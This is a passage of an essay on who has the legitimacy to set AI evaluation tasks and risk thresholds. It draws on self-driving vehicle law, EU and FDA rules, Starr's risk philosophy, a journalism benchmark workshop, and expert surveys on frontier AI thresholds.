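Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that comparing AI with people, on the grounds that society already accepts human driving, still leaves open how much harm is acceptable. Someone has to choose whether to compare the system with the average person or the best one, and whether it must do better than people on every metric or just one. They add that there may be a case for demanding more of AI than of people, for instance because its decisions are harder to contest.

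Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Imagine that a fleet of self-driving vehicles would prevent 100 deaths a year that human drivers now cause, but would kill 10 people in situations that any careful driver would have handled easily. The fleet would be far better on total deaths, but the families of those 10 people could reasonably say that the vehicles did not drive like a careful and competent human.

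The British wording can support either side. The fleet passes if the principles concern only overall rates, but fails if they also forbid errors that a careful driver would not make. If it fails, 90 more people die each year than if it had been allowed on the road. The objection shows that the principles need to deal with unusual failures separately from the total, and state how many of them the benefits can justify. It doesn't show that human baselines are useless, because the figure of 90 comes from a comparison with human drivers.

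### Who can object, and when?

| Law or regulator | Who settles the figure | Who can object beforehand | What can happen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, perhaps following a private standard | Anyone, but only to draft standards; a notified body, for some products | National authorities can demand changes or fine the provider |
| FDA, for devices such as IDx-DR | The manufacturer and the FDA | The FDA | Doctors and researchers can compare the published results with their own |
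| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Ministers, within Parliament's wording | The public and representative groups, and either House of Parliament | The government must monitor the vehicles against the principles |

Under the EU's rules, a hospital that buys a system can compare the declared accuracy with its own results and complain if they differ. A patient has much less information, because the instructions for use go to the hospital and the provider doesn't have to publish the technical documentation that explains why it chose the metric. By the time an authority asks for those reasons, the system may have been in use for years.

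The FDA can challenge a goal before anyone knows whether the product will meet it, when a challenge is more useful. British police chiefs were not bound by a goal set in advance when they changed their face-match threshold. The weakness of the American arrangement is that so few people take part. A researcher who thinks 85% sensitivity is too low for an eye disease may not learn of the goal until the product is on sale.

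Britain lets the most people object early, but mainly to general principles. Members of Parliament can easily debate whether a vehicle should be as safe as a careful driver. They are less likely to notice whether the model driver takes 0.5 or 0.75 seconds to react, although that choice determines which crashes count against the vehicle.

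## What would give someone the right to set the task and the threshold?

British ministers have the legal power to decide how safe a self-driving vehicle must be, and under the EU's AI Act a company may declare its own product accurate enough. Whether they should have these powers is a separate question, which political philosophers call a question of legitimacy. Legitimacy doesn't depend only on whether they choose well. Having the right to set a threshold doesn't guarantee setting a good one, and a company without that right may still pick the figure the public would have wanted.

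People who claim the right to decide can appeal to their expertise, their ownership of the system, the law, the consent of those exposed to the risk, or the fairness of the procedure they followed.

### Expertise and Starr's division of labour

A chest physician knows better than most voters which shadows on an X-ray suggest TB, and so should have more say over the labels. But medical training can't settle the decision threshold, which depends on how many healthy people it is worth troubling to find one more patient. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people should be in charge because they know better, since others can still ask who put the experts in charge even if the experts are right.

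Expertise is enough when people already agree on the aim. Once a health service has decided that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a statistician can work out the threshold, about 2%, without consulting anyone.

Khlaaf and Myers West describe a similar distinction that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr made in papers from 1976 and 1981. In Starr's account, analysts study what causes a risk, estimate how large it is and who bears it, and look for ways to reduce it. Society then decides which risks to accept, through decision-makers who weigh public attitudes as well as the analysts' estimates. Starr thought the technologist's role in a democracy ends with the estimate, and he saw technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society.

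One of Starr's examples shows why analysts can't determine by calculation alone which measure of harm ought to guide a decision. An accident might disable one person for a year, or 365 people for a day each. Both add up to 365 days of disability, so they are equally bad if harm is measured by a simple total. But many people think each further day is harder on the same person than the last. If the first day counts as 1 unit of harm, the second as 2, and so on (an invented scale), the person disabled for a year suffers 66,795 units, and the 365 people suffer 365 between them. Starr associated the simple total with autocracies and military organisations, and thought democracies used a mixture of both ways of counting.

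Starr did propose limits of his own for nuclear power, an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ a year and a lower one as a design target. The passage quoted by Khlaaf and Myers West gives the lower limit as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths a year per million people, although 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. Proposing limits is consistent with his division of labour as long as somebody else is free to reject them.

### Value choices inside the estimate

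Starr's critics doubt that anyone can keep values out of the estimate. In 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences tried to keep values out of "risk assessment" and confine them to "risk management", the stage at which officials decide what to do. Catron, summarising a discussion of that model, reports Scott Baker's objection that every step of an assessment relies on "best professional judgment", which is partly subjective.

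The unit of measurement alone can decide the result. Suppose a health service can afford one of two changes to its screening programme. The first would prevent 10 deaths among people who would otherwise live another 8 years, and the second would prevent 4 deaths among people who would live another 50. An analyst who counts deaths will favour the first, while one who counts years of life will favour the second, by 200 years to 80. Neither has made a mistake, but an official who sees only one of the totals may not realise that the analyst made an ethical choice in deciding what to count.

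Jasanoff, in *Risk and Regulation*, describes how unexamined social and cultural preferences enter the methods of policy analysis and then become "invisible, apolitical, and taken for granted". The hospital software that used cost in place of illness is an example from AI, because its developers had decided whose needs would count before anyone chose a cut-off.

This objection shows that analysts don't supply neutral facts, but some estimates are still better than others. Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality* that all rules for evaluating risk contain values, yet people can still apply and criticise them rationally. In the screening case, the analyst could publish both totals and explain the difference. Starr's division then still works as a rule about who has the final say, provided that society can also question what the analysts chose to count.

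### Ownership

A company that owns a model may decide what to design it for and whether to sell it. It may also hold itself to a stricter standard than anyone requires. But ownership doesn't entitle the company to set the threshold for safety, because the model also affects other people, just as owning a car doesn't entitle someone to set the speed limit on a shared road.

Ownership is enough to justify setting the task and threshold when the owner bears nearly all the harm. A newspaper that uses AI to search its own archive can decide how many missed documents it will accept. Once it publishes AI summaries, its readers and the people in the stories bear some of the harm from errors.

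Owners also have reasons to judge their products leniently. Kroll and colleagues attribute Boeing's failures with the 737 MAX to business pressure, which led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. They add that incentives often lead organisations to shift effort from safety to new functions, because safety work seems to add cost and delay. This conflict of interest is a reason not to let owners set the task and threshold alone, even when they know the system well.

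### Law and consent

A legal mandate establishes who put the experts in charge. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the airlines and manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Voters can remove the politicians who oversee the agency, and a court can check whether it followed the law.

But a mandate may be so vague that someone else has to make the decision, as with the EU's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy. It also comes from the people of only one country, although a pandemic that began with help from an AI model would spread to others. An agency with a clear mandate may still ignore what people want. Econlib describes opponents of the "riskless society", who complain that governments restrict free choice to provide costly protection that people don't need or want.

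Consent would answer that complaint. A patient who knows that a screening test misses one case in ten can accept or refuse the test. Pedestrians around a driverless taxi cannot refuse the risk, and neither can the people whose photographs the British police search. But if a risk to the public needed everyone's agreement, one person could block it. Even if each of 10,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a new plant, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 22,000.

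Some analysts therefore infer consent from behaviour. As a book review in The New York Review of Books describes this "revealed preferences" method, analysts find out which risks society has tolerated, assume that its attitude to them is satisfactory, and allow new risks that are no greater. Starr's upper limit, based on everyday risks, relied on similar reasoning.

People put up with many risks they never chose, so the risks they tolerate are weak evidence of the risks they would accept. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made a similar objection to the claim that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Likewise, someone may drive to work on a dangerous road because there is no bus, which doesn't show that they would accept an equal risk from a chatbot company.

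### A fair procedure

People who cannot agree on a threshold may still agree on how to choose one. A fair procedure would at least let those exposed to the risk speak before the decision, require the decision-maker to answer their objections, and allow someone independent to overturn the decision.

Iris Marion Young's political theory helps explain why it matters who sets the threshold, even when the threshold is a good one. Branford and Kraft, who used her account of oppression to criticise benchmarks, note that she treated domination as a different kind of injustice. Oppression limits people's ability to develop and express themselves, while domination excludes them from decisions and so undermines their ability to govern their own lives. A company that secretly picked the ideal threshold would harm no one through its choice of number, but it would still exclude people from a decision about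 risks to their own lives. Branford and Kraft think someone could argue that benchmarking dominates people in this sense, but they don't attempt the argument themselves.

The process for setting the British police's face-matching threshold would fail this test, because forces that lost leads could get the threshold changed, but people at risk of a false match had no say.

A fair procedure can still produce a wrongful task. If a well-run panel voted to use face recognition to find and persecute a minority, letting the minority speak at the hearing would not make the result acceptable. A procedure therefore needs limits that no vote can override, such as basic rights. It also needs a legal mandate, or the people who lose the argument can ignore the outcome.

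### Journalists design their own test

Some researchers have tried letting the people who will use a model help design its evaluation. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, describe a day-long workshop with 23 people from American journalism, including reporters, editors, engineers, managers and academics. They invited people who had already worked with generative AI. Before the workshop, participants rated how important it was to test various tasks and values. The researchers used these ratings and earlier studies to choose six tasks, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and transparency. Groups of three or four then discussed how to test a model on each.

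The participants found that one task could need several definitions. Length and appeal matter in a summary that readers will see, but bias and the naming of sources matter more if a reporter will use it for research. Some thought a tool for internal use could be less accurate than one for the public. The participants also asked who counted as an expert on the right answer, and suggested the audience, the editorial staff or the legal team, depending on the case.

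Some of them wanted one benchmark for all of journalism, which could put pressure on AI developers and help newsrooms choose a model. Many preferred a "cookbook" that would show each newsroom how to make its own test. Li and colleagues built a prototype of the cookbook, with three worked examples of extracting information from documents. Each example contains data, instructions for the model and code that a journalist can change.

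The participants therefore influenced what kind of test the researchers built, which is more than most people affected by a benchmark can do. But the researchers chose the participants, wrote the discussion questions and built the prototype. The workshop included no one simply as a reader, although many of the errors affect readers. No newsroom has to use the cookbook, and no AI developer has to respond to its results. Its influence would come from newsrooms refusing to buy models that did badly.

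### Who has been asked about risk thresholds?

Thresholds for advanced AI have mostly been a matter for specialists. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from autumn 2024 in which 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could add comments. The table shows their average answers about who should set thresholds.

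| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving the decision to companies, and one of their strongest points of agreement was that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They were neutral about basing risk thresholds on revealed preferences (−0.02). But support for panels doesn't settle the hardest questions, which are how many seats each group gets and what happens when the groups disagree, and a panel's decisions depend on both.

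Respondents also rated who should provide input, giving research institutions the highest score (1.43) and the public the lowest (0.66). AI companies (1.12) scored slightly higher than the people most affected by the risks (1.04). About a quarter of the respondents who named their sector worked in academia and only a fifth in civil society, so patients or factory workers might well have ranked the groups differently.

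Schuett and colleagues also reported on a public consultation that ran for about two months on the OECD's AI website. It asked six open questions, so people could raise matters that the survey had left out. Anyone could respond, but only 45 people did, and at least three of them had also taken part in the expert survey. When asked for useful publications, they recommended 79 resources, including 37 academic papers, which few people outside the field could have done. The results can inform policy, but no government or company had agreed to follow them.

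In February 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought experts together at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they came from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, an industry body, two organisations that evaluate AI and the EU AI Office. They acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements", which a precise probability can hide, and called for continuous engagement with civil society and the public. The experts could only exchange views, and the published summary doesn't represent the OECD's official position.

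The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a later closed session in which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify AI risks that nobody should accept. They came from governments, AI companies, civil society and universities. The Future Society had already helped launch a campaign for enforceable "red lines", but only governments could make such limits binding.

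Governments and companies have made promises about consultation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would define such thresholds too. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors. The companies' pledge was voluntary, and Stelling and colleagues later found almost no sign that companies had asked the public or regulators how much risk was acceptable.

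The British arrangement for self-driving vehicles is the one described so far that comes closest to giving public input some force, because Parliament can block the principles after the consultation. Even there, the minister doesn't have to accept what the groups consulted recommend.

### Participation without power

This record supports the most serious objection to participation, which is that it can make a decision look legitimate without changing who controls it. Ziosi and colleagues report a related worry about "pluralism washing", a term critics use for technical methods that claim to balance many people's values in an AI system but do nothing about bias and unequal power in the industry. A company could likewise consult 500 people, quote the most favorable responses in a press release and keep the threshold it had already chosen.

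The remedy is to decide beforehand what participants can change. For example, a panel's threshold could take effect unless the regulator published reasons for rejecting it within 60 days. Non-binding advice can still be useful, since the journalists noticed differences between tasks that a model developer might have missed. But a company that only asked for advice shouldn't claim that the public agreed to its threshold.

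### Can the public judge rare risks?

Others object that people misjudge rare events. As an example, Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, notes that fewer than 20% of American drivers and passengers wore seat belts at the time. Laboratory studies suggested that many thought an accident too unlikely to worry about. Yet in 1977 motor vehicles caused 47,700 deaths and 1.9 million disabling injuries in a population of about 220 million, or one disabling injury for every 116 people. At that average risk, a person would have about a 35% chance of at least one such injury over 50 years.

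A panel can correct this kind of mistake by giving its members the lifetime figure as well as the risk of a single trip. But people can also disagree with experts without being mistaken. Research on risk perception has found that people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether they can control it and whether its burdens fall fairly. Someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from mountain climbing, but not from a neighbour's chemical plant, hasn't misunderstood the number. Shrader-Frechette argues that laypeople are often more rational about risk than people assume.

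Experts misjudge rare events too. Kroll and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Poor risk assessment and overconfidence in the machine's design led operators and regulators to ignore or discount incidents. Members of a mixed panel would also make errors, but they might make different ones and notice one another's.

### Slowness and cost

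Deliberation also takes time, and AI models change quickly. The governments at Seoul wanted to define their thresholds before the Paris summit nine months later. When the summit came, the agenda in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* still included a panel called "Why (or why not) thresholds?"

Not every choice needs a new deliberation. The public's view of how many deaths are tolerable is unlikely to change with each new model, whereas a biology test may be useless within a year. A panel could set the tolerable level of harm every few years and let technical staff replace the tests, as long as they explained how each new test related to that level. A temporary limit could apply while the panel was deciding. This arrangement would not help much with frontier models if nobody could estimate the probability of harm, but a company deciding quickly on its own would lack that estimate too.

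Cost is a more practical problem. Journalists at the workshop said their organisations lacked the time and staff to create good test data. If 200 newsrooms each spent 50 hours on a test, they would use 10,000 hours and still have no common score. A shared benchmark might take 2,000 hours and let all of them compare models. (These figures are invented.)

Newsrooms could share the data and choose their own weights. Suppose a common test counts two kinds of error in 100 summaries:

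| Model | Invented details | Omitted details | Harm if an invention counts 5 | Harm if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 22 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 29 | 9 |

A newsroom that publishes summaries without much checking might count an invention as five times as bad as an omission and choose A. One whose reporters check every detail against the documents might count both errors equally and choose B. Both newsrooms can use the same dataset to make that choice, but it must resemble their work, and someone has to decide which errors to count. A small paper that covers court cases in Spanish may still need a separate test.

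### Disagreement between countries

The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14), but about two-thirds of those who gave their location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. A panel of the same experts would have a weak claim to set those thresholds for people in India or Nigeria.

For many uses of AI, countries don't need to agree. The Philippines and Britain can use different thresholds for TB screening, just as two clinics can, and they may also differ on how much to spend to find each case.

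When a harm can cross borders, the least careful country can determine the risk for everyone. If nine countries each allow a one in a million chance a year that an AI model will help to start a pandemic, and a tenth allows one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in 990 a year, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth country. People in the other nine face that risk without having voted for the government that allowed it. A common upper limit would protect them, and each country could still set a stricter one.

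Scientists, at least, can agree on such limits. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese researchers proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They did not say how large an increase would count as substantial, so whoever designs the test would still have to choose the threshold.
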